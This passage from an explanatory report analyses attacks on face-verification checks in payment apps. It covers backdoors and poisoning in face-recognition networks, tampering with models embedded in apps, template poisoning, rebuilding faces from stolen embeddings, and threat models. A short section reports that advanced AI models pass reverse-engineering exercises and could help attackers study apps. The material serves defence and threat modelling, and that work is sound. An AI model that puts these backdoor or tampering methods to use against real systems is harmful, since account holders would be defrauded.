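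Real glasses gave uneven results. The researchers photographed five people from five angles in each of two pairs, sunglasses and reading glasses. To test one person, they trained the network on photos of the other four and on digitally edited pictures. With the sunglasses, the attack succeeded in all photos of two people after 40 false training samples, but still failed in at least one photo of each of the other three after 200. With the reading glasses and 80 samples, it succeeded in at least one of the five photos of each person. Ordinary glasses can therefore work as a trigger, but five people and five angles are too few to estimate how reliably.

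### Customers the network has never seen

The network in that experiment could only recognise people from its training data. A payment app compares embeddings of customers who joined after training, so an insider has no label for a future customer and can't tie a trigger to that person. The result applies most directly to a staff entrance whose operator trains the network on pictures of its employees.

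In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) got around this limit by making one person's face match everyone else's. Their network computed 1,792 numbers from each of two pictures. Two further layers learned to decide from the differences between the two lists whether the pictures showed the same person.

During training, the researchers replaced one picture in some of the pairs with a photo of the attacker and labelled those pairs "same person". Three members of the team played the attacker in separate experiments, each supplying ten photos for training and three others for testing. None of the 5,749 people they tried to impersonate had appeared in the training data.

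When the false pairs made up 1% of the training data, a single try succeeded 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the person and the photo. At 3%, the range was 85% to 98%. With three tries, the rates rose to about 85% and 99%, respectively. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports a success rate of more than 90% for the method at 1%, which is higher than any single-try result at that level.

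The attacker needed far more access than Chen's insider did. The team assumed complete control of training, and it built more than 20 million training pairs, so 1% means over 200,000 false ones. Even without poisoning, the network accepted the three researchers as other people in 0.6% to 1.8% of tries, at least 55 times the 1-in-10,000 rate used in earlier examples.

More importantly, the team changed only the layers that made the final decision. A bank that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no such layers, and a single picture cannot then match everybody, because different people's embeddings are almost perpendicular to one another. For any set of perpendicular templates, the squares of one picture's similarities to them add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.7, each match adds at least 0.49 to that sum, so the picture can match at most two of them. Real templates are only roughly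 perpendicular, which allows somewhat more matches, but far fewer than the bank has customers.

### Merging two people with one edit

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, planted a back door in the embeddings themselves. They made a network treat two chosen people as the same person, without a trigger and without further training. The attacker takes the average embedding of each person, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and removes from every embedding $v$ the direction in which those two differ:

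$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d, \qquad d = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert}$$

Suppose the attacker's average embedding is (1, 0, 0) and the victim's is (0, 1, 0). They are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. After the edit, both become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and match perfectly. A third person's embedding at (0, 0, 1) does not change. When embeddings have 512 numbers instead of three, the edit removes one direction out of 512, so most people's embeddings barely change.

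The attacker can build this step into the network's last-layer weights with a single matrix multiplication, so the altered model keeps the original's size and structure. The researchers also stretched the space slightly, because the edit spreads out the pictures of the two merged people and could push some of them apart again.

On a standard test set, the edited network accepted pictures of the two people as matching 94.8% of the time on average. For the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the rate was 98.5%. The network's accuracy for everyone else fell only from 99.35% to 99.30%. On a harder test set, which called for a stricter threshold, the average success rate was 77.5%, and a second network reached only 67.5%. A bank's threshold would probably be stricter than the one in the standard test, where the network got about 1 in 150 ordinary comparisons wrong.

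An attacker using this back door can show the camera their own face, pass liveness detection, and match the victim's template. They need the network's weights and photos of both people, but not the training data, the template or the threshold. They must choose the victim before the bank installs the model. Zehavi and colleagues put four merged pairs into one network, and each still matched about 98% of the time or more, so the method works for a handful of chosen victims.

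A similar edit scatters one person's embeddings so that their pictures no longer match each other. That would lock a customer out of their own account or hide a known fraudster, as dodging with a printed pattern does.

### A back door in liveness detection

A liveness detector also learns from examples, so an attacker can poison it. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) chose one false face, a picture shown on a screen, as the trigger. They hid its features in training pictures of live people through barely visible changes and kept the label "live". The detector learned to associate those features with live people.

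The trained detectors accepted the trigger every time in two settings and 43% of the time in a third. But the attacker had to replace 50% to 80% of the live training pictures, which is close to controlling the whole collection. The paper describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as small, but in one of the two settings where the attack always worked, the average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, enough for a careful tester to notice. In the other, it fell slightly.

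The trigger was also a picture of one particular person. To get into an account, that picture would have to match the account holder's template too, so the attacker would need to choose the victim before training or combine the attack with a back door in the matcher.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | Amount changed | Success rate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Training pictures | 57 pictures | Over 90% with purple sunglasses | Target must be in the training data |
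| Guo and colleagues | Training pairs | 1–3% of over 20 million | 56–98% per try | Needs learned decision layers |
| Zehavi and colleagues | Last layer of the network | One matrix | 68–95% on average | Victim chosen in advance |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues | Live training pictures | 50–80% of them | 43–100% | Works for one chosen false face |

### Supplied models and models inside apps

A bank that buys a face-recognition system has to trust everyone who handled the model before it arrived. In Guo and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the company that trains the network for a client. Zehavi and colleagues describe someone who downloads a public network, edits it and uploads the result as an improved version. A changed last layer would not look suspicious, because developers often retrain only that layer. Because so many apps share the same software kits, one corrupted model could reach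 hundreds of them.

An attacker can also change a model after its release. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, took model files out of finished Android apps, added a small network that looks for a trigger object, and put the files back. In a face check, the altered model's output is

$$y = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

where $b$ is the real embedding of the face in front of the camera and $a$ is one that the attacker computed from a photo of the owner. The switch $m$ is 1 if the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise. Anyone who holds up the trigger therefore receives the owner's embedding.

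The team tried this on 116 apps with models inside them, and 54 (47%) still ran normally afterwards, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. Many of the apps used their models for other things, such as editing photos, so the 54 successes were not all against face checks. The team did demonstrate the effect in a face-authentication app. Of the 62 failures, 34 occurred because the app detected the repackaging. Most of the others occurred because the researchers' software did not support the file format or input type.

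The paper reports a 93.5% success rate for activating the back door, but this is the trigger detector's overall accuracy, which includes photos without the trigger. The detector found the best trigger, a printed warning icon, in 89% of the photos that showed it, and a handwritten sign in only 58%.

The danger from a corrupted model depends on where the matching happens. If a server does the matching, replacing a matching model on the phone achieves nothing, because the server uses its own. An attacker could corrupt the liveness model on their own phone, but skipping the liveness test or swapping the image afterwards is simpler. If an app does its own matching on the phone, the attacker has to get the altered model onto the victim's phone and then get hold of the phone. Some apps download their models while running, which gives an attacker on the network a chance to substitute one.

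The app can prevent most substitutions by verifying a digital signature on the model file before using it. DeepPayload also recommends encrypting the file and running the model in secure hardware, as Face ID does.

### What a search for back doors can establish

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a back door, because the tester probably won't present a trigger that only the attacker knows. It is also unlikely to reveal an edit that makes the model treat two people as the same person. A test collection of 5,000 people contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, so even if both people are in it, the edit adds only one falsely matched pair.

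Some detection methods try to reconstruct the trigger. One that Li and colleagues describe checks each name a model can output, looking for one that unusually small changes to a picture can produce. This suits a model with a fixed list of people, as in the 2017 experiment, but a network that outputs embeddings has no such list. Zehavi and colleagues also argue that searches for a trigger would miss their attack because it doesn't use one.

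They propose another test. Training normally leaves the last layer able to produce embeddings in all 512 directions. Their edit removes one, and a standard calculation on the weights reveals the loss. But the layer has more inputs than outputs, so the attacker can use a spare combination of inputs to restore the missing direction without separating the two people again. The researchers showed how to hide the edit this way, and the test then finds nothing unusual.

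A positive result from one of these tests is good reason to reject a model, but a model that passes may still contain a kind of back door that the test can't detect. Comparing the model with a trusted original is a stronger check because it reveals any change in the weights, but it requires an original that can be trusted. A signature has the same limit, because it proves only that the bank is running the file the supplier approved, and that file could already have contained a back door.

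A bank can also run a sample of accepted faces through a second network from an unrelated supplier. If the first network wrongly treats two people as the same person, the second should still distinguish them. An attacker would have to corrupt both networks to avoid detection, but the bank would have to investigate many disagreements caused only by poor pictures.

### Templates that adapt to the attacker

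People age, grow beards and buy new glasses, so some systems update a user's stored template with recently accepted pictures. An attacker can exploit this without altering the recognition model. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues showed in 2012 that a series of carefully chosen false faces could gradually shift a template until the system accepted the attacker. They tested a simple face-recognition method that predates deep networks. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that keep several templates per person and to attackers who know less about the system.

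Suppose each accepted picture moves the template a fifth of the way towards itself, and the system accepts anything within 45 degrees. The stranger in the first toy example is 61 degrees from the owner's template, so the system rejects them. The stranger first presents an altered face 45 degrees from the template, which moves the template 9 degrees towards the stranger's own face. A second altered face, 45 degrees from the new position, moves it another 9. The stranger is now 43 degrees away and passes with their own face. The template has moved 18 degrees in total, so the owner can usually still get in and has no reason to suspect anything.

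Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, tested this kind of attack on systems that use deep networks. Their attacker has one photo of the owner and can stand in front of the camera, but cannot inject images or read the template. The attacker alters their appearance in small steps, using the same principle as the printed glasses. An attacker who knew the network succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten altered faces. The rate fell to about 15% when the attacker had to design the faces on a substitute network.

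When a classifier learns the template, an easier attack is to insert a false picture directly. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues undermined such a system with a single crafted image, but they assumed the attacker could add it to the training data. A phone's secure storage should prevent that.

The gradual attack requires repeated access to the camera used to log in to the account, so it is more plausible for a relative or colleague than for a thief who has just stolen a phone. If a company's server updates templates from selfies taken on the customer's phone, the attacker can send the altered faces remotely. In that case the attacker may have easier options, such as a deepfake.

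The risk of corruption depends heavily on the rules for updating templates. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Windows Hello, the face and fingerprint sign-in built into Windows, asks for a PIN or password before it updates a template. Face ID can update after it accepts a face, or after it rejects one if someone promptly enters the correct passcode. A relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode might therefore alter the template unintentionally.

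Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a detector that checks the direction of successive updates, because the attack pushes the template steadily towards one face and most genuine changes do not. When the two error rates were set equal, the detector missed 7% to 14% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged the same share of genuine ones. It caught more than 99% of attacks after two altered faces. A false alarm does little harm, because the system can skip the update or ask for a PIN without rejecting the customer.

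### Replacing a template outright

Someone with administrator rights may be able to tamper with a stored face record directly, without gradual steps. In 2025 the security researchers Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald used administrator rights on a computer with Windows Hello to put one person's face template into another user's record. The first person could then sign in as the second.

An administrator who replaces a user's stored face template gains access beyond the computer they already control. The administrator can then use the user's private key, even if it is locked in protected hardware, to reach company services that trust that user. Microsoft offers a stricter mode that isolates templates and matching from administrators, but it requires suitable hardware.

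A bank's server has the same weakness if an employee can write to its template database. The bank can store each template with a message authentication code computed from the template and the account number. A template copied from another account would then fail verification, as long as the employee cannot obtain the key.

### From a stolen embedding to a face

An embedding is a list of numbers that contains enough information to rebuild a face that matches. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a network to turn embeddings back into pictures. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 95.2% of the rebuilt faces matched the original picture, and 58.1% matched a different picture of the same person. The first rate is the better guide to a thief's chances against the system the embedding came from, while the second is closer to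 the chances at another company, which has its own picture of the customer.

An attacker may be able to obtain an embedding without breaking into the database. Tan, Zhou and Li (2021), in *The Many-faced God*, examined systems that reveal how far apart two faces are, using a self-service terminal at a Chinese entry and exit bureau as their example. The attacker enters the victim's ID number, presents a different face and reads the distance. For embeddings of length 1, each answer gives one equation:

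$$a_i \cdot v = 1 - \frac{D_i^2}{2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the embedding of the face the attacker presents, $D_i$ is the distance the system reveals, and $v$ is the victim's unknown embedding. In the toy example with three numbers, if the attacker presents faces with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and works out similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the victim's embedding must be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Recovering an embedding of 128 numbers takes 128 sufficiently different faces if the revealed distances are exact. Tan and colleagues then used a second network to turn the recovered embedding into a picture.

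A system that answers only yes or no reveals much less, and a limit of five attempts ends the search long before the 128th. The attacker must also know the embeddings of the faces they present, which is easier if the network is public.

A rebuilt face is only a picture, so the attacker still has to get it past liveness detection or inject it. To attack one customer, a photo from social media would usually work as well and is free. A stolen database is more useful for large-scale attacks because it links each face to an account and includes people who have no public photos. In some systems, the phone computes the embedding and the server accepts it without proof of where it came from, so the attacker can send the stolen embedding itself and doesn't need a picture.

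### What template protection and secure hardware prevent

A company can't protect a face template the way it protects a password, by storing only a *hash*, a scrambled code that stays the same only if the input is identical. Two pictures of one face never give exactly the same embedding, so their hashes would be unrelated. The company can encrypt stored templates, but in most systems the server has to decrypt them to compare faces. Encryption therefore protects the templates in a stolen backup, but not from an intruder who controls the running server or has the key.

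Another approach, which specialists call *cancelable biometrics*, stores a transformed version of the embedding. In a simple form, the company chooses a secret rotation $R$ for each customer and applies it to both the template $t$ and every new capture $x$. Rotations preserve angles, so

$$(Rx) \cdot (Rt) = x \cdot t$$

and the system can use the same threshold. For example, a secret rule might turn (a, b, c) into (b, c, −a). The template (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.8, 0, −0.6), and the genuine capture (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (0.6, 0, −0.8). Their similarity is still 0.96. A thief who gets only the rotated template can't feed it directly into an ordinary reconstruction network, and the company can cancel it by choosing a new rotation.

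If the thief also steals the rotation, they can reverse it and recover the original embedding, so the company has to store the rotation separately, for instance on the customer's phone. Some schemes use transformations that nobody can fully reverse, but these discard information and may make matching less accurate. Others divide the template between several servers, so that breaking into one isn't enough to recover it.

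Keeping each template in secure hardware on the phone, as Face ID does, leaves no central database to steal, so a thief would have to break into phones one at a time. If the hardware also controls every change to a template, malicious software cannot replace one, even with administrator rights. But Lovisotto and colleagues' attack submits altered faces through the camera and the normal update process, so the hardware would store them as it stores genuine ones. The hardware would also run a model with a back door if the manufacturer had signed that model.

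None of these measures helps once a thief has rebuilt a usable picture, because it will match the customer's next template too.

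## What should a designer assume about the attacker?

A company has to decide whom a face check should stop before it can judge the check. A relative who gradually shifts a template and a gang that injects deepfakes from modified phones have different means, and a defence against one may not stop the other. Security engineers record their choice of attacker in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For a face check, it helps to add the number of attempts and the stage of the check that the attacker targets.

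### A template for the threat model

The right-hand column fills in the template for an invented attacker who targets account recovery.

| Line | What the designer writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants, and whether any victim will do | Control of any customer's account |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the victim, the app and the model | The victim's photo and personal data, and the app's code, but not the server's network |
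| Access | What the attacker controls | A modified phone, but not the customer's |
| Attempts | How many tries, counted across all accounts | 1,000 a month, at most five per account |
| Budget | Money, time and skill | $5,000 and one capable programmer |
| Stage | Training, enrolment, login or recovery | Recovery |

If the company also states the loss it will tolerate, it has a testable claim. For example, if it accepts an average of one stolen account a month from this attacker, no more than 0.1% of the 1,000 attempts can succeed. The company can't test a supplier's promise that its product "stops deepfakes" in the same way.

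The attacker's goal affects which customers are at risk. An attacker who wants one particular person's account has to beat whatever protects that person, while one who will take any account can look for the customers who are easiest to impersonate. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a related distinction between targeted attacks, which need a specific error, and untargeted ones, for which any error will do.

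Some attackers want to keep legitimate users out rather than get in themselves. If a system locks an account after five failed attempts, a stranger can shut a customer out by failing five times on purpose. Adler (2007), in *Biometrics system security*, also counts denial of service as a security failure, along with leaks that help someone attack another system.

The attacker's assumed budget should reflect the price of available tools. The World Economic Forum found that three of the eight injection products it evaluated were free and the other five cost roughly $10 to $3,000. It also looked at 17 face-swapping programs, of which only five could swap faces live and three of those could send the result straight into a verification session. It judged these programs by their documentation without testing them, so the number of useful ones may be lower.

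### The network is one target among several

Engineers drew up maps of such attacks long before deep networks took over face recognition. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*, warned that biometric systems had to withstand attacks from different sources, especially in unattended remote uses such as e-commerce. In a journal article of the same year, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, they marked eight points where someone could attack. They used fingerprints as their example, but the same diagram works for faces:

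```
          2                4                8
camera -------> network -------> matcher -------> decision
  1                3                5
                                    ^
                                    | 7
                                    |
                                templates
                                    6
```

| Point | What the attacker does | Example in a face check |
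|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the camera something false | A photo, a mask or printed glasses |
| 2 | Replaces the picture after the camera | An injected deepfake, or a swap after the liveness test |
| 3 | Takes over the step that computes the embedding | A back door in the network |
| 4 | Replaces the embedding | Sending a stolen embedding to the server |
| 5 | Corrupts the comparison | Poisoned layers that decide whether two faces match |
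| 6 | Changes a stored template | An administrator puts one user's face in another's record |
| 7 | Changes the template on its way to the matcher | Tampering between the database and the matching server |
| 8 | Overrides the result | A modified app turns a "no" into a "yes" |

Only attacks at points 3 and 5 target the model itself. Printed glasses exploit a weakness in the network, but they enter through the camera at point 1. Buying a more accurate network may therefore leave most points in the diagram as vulnerable as before. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found that attackers of deployed systems have methods other than adversarial examples.

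The diagram needs some additions for a modern payment app. It has no separate box for liveness detection and doesn't show the network's training data. It also relies on the template coming from a trustworthy enrolment. At onboarding, the reference picture comes from an identity document that the applicant supplies, so a fraudster can tamper with both sides of the comparison, as the man who defrauded ABN AMRO did. Account recovery can also bypass everything in the diagram if a help desk resets the account without a face check.

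### Six attackers

| Attacker | Starts with | Can do | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone thief | The registered phone, sometimes its passcode | Show the phone a photo, or enrol another face if the passcode allows it | Time before the owner reacts |
| Relative | Repeated access to the phone, perhaps a similar face | Pass as the owner, use the owner's face during sleep, or shift the template | The skill to modify an app |
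| Fraud group | Photos and documents of many people, and modified phones | Inject deepfakes, and spread attempts over accounts and companies | The customers' own phones |
| Malware operator | A recording of the victim's face, ID pictures and intercepted text messages | Take over the account from another phone | The private key in the victim's phone |
| Insider or supplier | Access to training data, the model, templates or support tools | Plant a back door, replace a template or leak the network | Access to every part of the system |
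| Colluding owner | A genuine face, document and account | Pass every check, then hand over the account | Access to other people's accounts |

These roles can overlap. A fraud group can buy recordings from a malware operator or bribe an employee, and a phone thief can be a relative. So the company should ask what each attacker would gain by adding one item from another row.

A colluding owner can help others more by using the enrolment back door that Chen and colleagues described in 2024. In their example, a student wears a specially designed pattern while registering at a university gate, then sells copies of it, and anyone who wears a copy passes as the student. This is a serious failure at a gate, because any registered person can let in any number of strangers. In a one-to-one check at a bank, the pattern gives access only to the account of the person who enrolled it. It would still help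 someone who rents out an account, because the renter could pass later checks without needing the owner again.

### Four default assumptions

Designers should assume that the attacker has the victim's photo and personal data. In the criminal cases on record, the attackers began with real people's documents and faces. Some customers have no public photos, but the company can't tell which ones, and a landlord or hotel may have a copy of their passport. The company may spend more than it needs to on some customers by assuming this, but if it wrongly treats faces as secret, an attacker may need only a photo. Designers shouldn't assume that the attacker has everything, though, because a photo contains no infrared depth map and someone who knows a customer's birthday may not know their passcode.

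When a server checks the face, the designer should assume that the attacker owns the device that captures it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* makes the same assumption, and warns that the server can still make mistakes, such as failing to validate what the phone sends. The assumption is too strong for a guarded terminal, or for a login that needs a private key in the customer's registered phone, because the attacker must first gain access to someone else's device.

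*The attacker can study the app.* Anyone can install a payment app, copy its files and take them apart. The company should expect an attacker to find any password, hidden test mode or checksum key in the app. Such analysis takes skill and time, and it reveals less about the server, whose code the customer never receives.

*After a refusal, the attacker tries elsewhere.* According to the World Economic Forum, groups that attack onboarding change devices and network addresses so that their attempts don't look related. Suppose a deepfake passes 2% of the time and each account locks after five tries. If the tries are independent, an attacker with one victim has about a 9.6% chance of getting in. An attacker with photos of 200 customers can expect to get into about 19 accounts without exceeding the limit on any account.

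A designer should also assume that the attacker can practise elsewhere. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) concludes from a set of documented cases that real attackers begin by finding some way to query a model without limit. For a face check, that could be the supplier's public service or another company's app built on the same software kit. This assumption fits a fraud group much better than a relative who wants one person's money and has less use for a second company's system.

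### When the attacker knows the model

A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, a *grey-box* attacker knows some of the details, and a *black-box* attacker knows none. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) rates white-box attacks as generally impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, an intruder who can copy a bank's face-recognition network may also be able to change its customer records.

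They make an exception for companies that have suffered a break-in and for models that ship to users, who can take them apart. In one study they cite, grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks, so the assumption can change the result considerably.

The designer of a payment app should assume that the attacker has full knowledge of any liveness or matching model inside the app. The same applies to a network that anyone can download, even if it runs on the bank's server, unless the bank has retrained it. For a supplier's private network, the designer should assume a grey-box attacker, who may be able to become a customer and query it. If the threat model includes an insider at the supplier, it is reasonable to assume full knowledge of that network too.

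A private model may not stay private. A misconfigured web service at Clearview AI, which searches for faces in a large collection of photos, exposed training data and code. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes how an attacker could have run the model locally and queried it as often as they liked, but it does not describe anyone exploiting the leak.

Secrecy is also hard to restore. A customer can change a leaked password in a minute, but a bank that replaces a leaked network needs new templates for everyone, since embeddings from two networks aren't comparable. If it kept no enrolment pictures, its customers have to enrol again. A bank can reasonably keep its network secret to make attacks harder, but it should also know what would happen if the network leaked.

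### Do researchers study attacks that nobody needs?

Gilmer and colleagues argued that much research on adversarial examples was disconnected from real security problems. They counted well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing case. For instance, researchers had designed stickers that make a network misread a stop sign, but someone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can knock it over.

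Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker at a guarded entrance would prefer a good disguise to the printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues, because a disguise fools the guard as well as the computer. This objection is weaker for a selfie taken at home, where nobody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a thief with a stolen phone as free to show the camera anything. A bank can therefore take little reassurance from their argument, because its attackers have more freedom than those in the research on faint changes. The main constraint on them is that an employee may look at the stored selfie later.

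*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) took the criticism further. A gradient, which was used to design the printed glasses, measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The team found no incident involving gradients in a public database of AI failures. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unable to classify with confidence in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in the small sample that the team examined closely, the criminals had used decades-old tricks.

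This evidence may miss well-designed adversarial examples, because a page that makes a detector confidently wrong would not appear among the uncertain ones. In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. An attacker's skill can matter a good deal. In a contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field.

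*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical case about software that detects network intrusions, partly on the grounds that outsiders aren't supposed to query such systems. But a face check has to accept pictures from strangers, and it usually returns a result within seconds.

Attackers can also optimise without gradients, as query attacks do, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the same point about malware. Cao and colleagues tested this approach against liveness detection by lighting printed portraits with coloured light and having a computer search for colours that worked, using only the pass or fail result. The portraits fooled a liveness model more than 96% of the time and got through the whole face-recognition pipeline 88% of the time. The attack needs little more than a smart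 light bulb, but anyone nearby would notice it.

Cao and colleagues then surveyed people in the industry, who considered sophisticated invisible attacks less dangerous than visible but easy ones. Some reported that easy attacks like these had already threatened their products. Cao and colleagues had an interest in that answer, since the survey included their own attack, but it agrees with the record of actual crimes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They found that all the threat models they examined applied somewhere in practice, although researchers often gave the attacker more access than was realistic.

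The best reply to the sceptics is that attackers switch to another method when a cheap one stops working. Attacks on face checks provide some evidence for this. Chinese suppliers had largely stopped replayed videos by the time Li and colleagues tested them, but deepfakes still got through. In Thailand, malware that records faces appeared soon after the country began enforcing face verification. The next method was also fairly cheap in both cases, so neither suggests that criminals will turn to back doors while they can buy a deepfake for $50.

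A designer can therefore rank the available methods by the money and effort they require, and protect against the least demanding first. The ranking needs revising whenever a defence blocks a method. If signed cameras made injection impractical, for example, attackers would have to put something in front of a lens, and coloured light or printed patterns would move up the list. Public catalogues can help keep the list current. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE's catalogue now comes out monthly and lets users separate emerging techniques from mature ones.

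The dispute matters for spending, because robust training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Raff and colleagues compare the expected costs of an ordinary model and a robust one. Leaving out the cost of training, their model implies that robust training pays if it lowers accuracy by less than

$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial, and $k$ the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. The formula assumes that every adversarial input beats the ordinary model, while the robust one gets them wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong.

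Suppose accuracy is 99% and 0.1% of inputs are adversarial, the upper end of Grother's rough estimate for attackers of all kinds. If all mistakes cost the same, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. But accepting a thief costs a bank far more than asking an honest customer to try again. If it costs 100 times as much, the bank could accept a loss of about 9 points in accuracy.

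However, $p$ should include only the attacks that robust training would stop. If only one attacker in 100 uses an adversarial pattern and the rest use ordinary deepfakes, the acceptable loss falls back to 0.1 points. On the evidence so far, the share using adversarial patterns seems even lower, so most banks would do better to spend the money on liveness detection and securing the path from the camera to the server.

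### Will AI make apps easier to take apart?

Designers should assume that an attacker can study the app, although doing so has so far required scarce skills. In the 2021 study of server checks, two specialists had to work by hand on the apps that detected every automated test. AI systems that find software flaws may make such work easier.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures this ability with 95 exercises, including some in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). On the expert-level exercises, the average pass rate was 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and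 22 seconds. The institute estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours.

People outside laboratories can also use such a system. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 is generally available and links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well when the user gave it more guidance.

The published results don't include a test on a face-check app, so it is an inference that attackers could use these systems to find flaws in one. An exercise with a known solution is also easier to work on than a commercial product, whose server may notice strange requests. But some exercises involved unpacking deliberately obscured code, and app developers obscure their code in similar ways to protect their liveness tests. Studying an app therefore seems likely to take less work than it did in 2021.

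Making a system cheaper to study mainly lowers the fixed cost of an attack. In the earlier example, an attacker with a $2,000 fixed cost and an average profit of $10 per attempt broke even after 200 attempts. If $1,500 of the fixed cost paid for a specialist's time and AI cut that expense to $150, the attacker would break even after 65 attempts. An attack that loses money on every attempt would still lose money unless the AI also found a flaw that raised the success rate.

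Companies can use the same systems to examine their own apps before release. They benefit only if they also fix the flaws they find and get customers to install the new version. A company that relies on hidden code to make up for a weak server would probably lose the most.

### One payment app, four decisions

Suppose a payment app uses a face check on the phone at login, and the phone then signs a random number with its private key. A transfer above $1,000 also needs a face check on the server. A customer with a new phone enters a code from a text message and passes a server check. A customer who has lost both the phone and the phone number can recover the account with a picture of an identity document and a server check.

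| Occasion | Main attackers | What they already have | Whose phone captures the face | What a success gives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Phone thief, relative | The registered phone, perhaps its passcode | The owner's | Payments up to $1,000 |
| Large transfer | A thief or relative who is already logged in | The registered phone and a photo | The owner's, if the server insists on it | One large payment |
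| Change of phone | Malware operator, fraud group | A photo or recording, sometimes the text code | The attacker's | A newly registered phone |
| Account recovery | Fraud group | A photo and a copy of an identity document | The attacker's | A new phone, number and password |

For login, the designer should assume that the attacker is holding the customer's phone and may have watched them type the passcode. A distant fraud group can't log in with a deepfake alone, because it doesn't have the private key on the phone. An attacker in the customer's family may also look like them and be able to try again on another day.

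If the server accepts video for a large transfer only from the registered phone, a thief has to fool that phone's camera or tamper with the phone without losing the private key. If it accepts video from any phone, the thief can use a modified one at home, and the server check adds less protection than its designer expected. The threat model should also include a scammer who has persuaded the real owner to approve the payment.

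When a customer changes phones, an attacker needs both a convincing face and the text code. The company can multiply the success rates against these two protections only if getting past one doesn't help the attacker with the other. Suppose a deepfake passes 2% of the time, and a fraud group can intercept the victim's text messages in 10% of cases. If the two are independent, 0.2% of attempts succeed. But a malware operator who recorded the victim's face may also be reading their messages, in which case the code adds little protection and the success rate is close to 2%.

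Recovery skips the text code because the customer has supposedly lost the number. A fraud group with good copies of identity documents then has to pass little more than the server check. It succeeds about 2% of the time, ten times as often as through a change of phone, so it will choose recovery however strong the login is. In 1,000 attempts it would take over about 20 accounts, while the company in the template was prepared to lose one.

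After a successful recovery, the group has a registered phone and can pass the login check with a face of its own. A large transfer still requires the victim's face, but the group can reuse a deepfake that has already fooled the same liveness test, so it will probably pass more than 2% of the time.

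## Which tests and limits fit those assumptions?

In the recovery example, a fraud group takes over about 20 accounts a month from a company that is prepared to lose only one a month. The company can buy a better liveness test, but it then has to judge the supplier's evidence for it. It can also make a stolen account less valuable. Published standards help with both, though none covers all six attackers.

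### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attacks, defines how laboratories measure and report results but leaves others to set the pass mark. The usual measure is the share of false-face attempts in which the system accepts the attacker as the account holder.

| Standard | Size of the attack test | Most false faces accepted | False match rate | Genuine users rejected |
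|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, onboarding | Not fixed | Under 7% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| NIST, login | Not fixed | Under 7% (recommended) | 1 in 10,000 in every group | Under 5% (recommended) |
| FIDO face verification, Level 1 | 2,100 attempts, 15 people | 7% for each kind, 4% overall | 1 in 100 | 7% |
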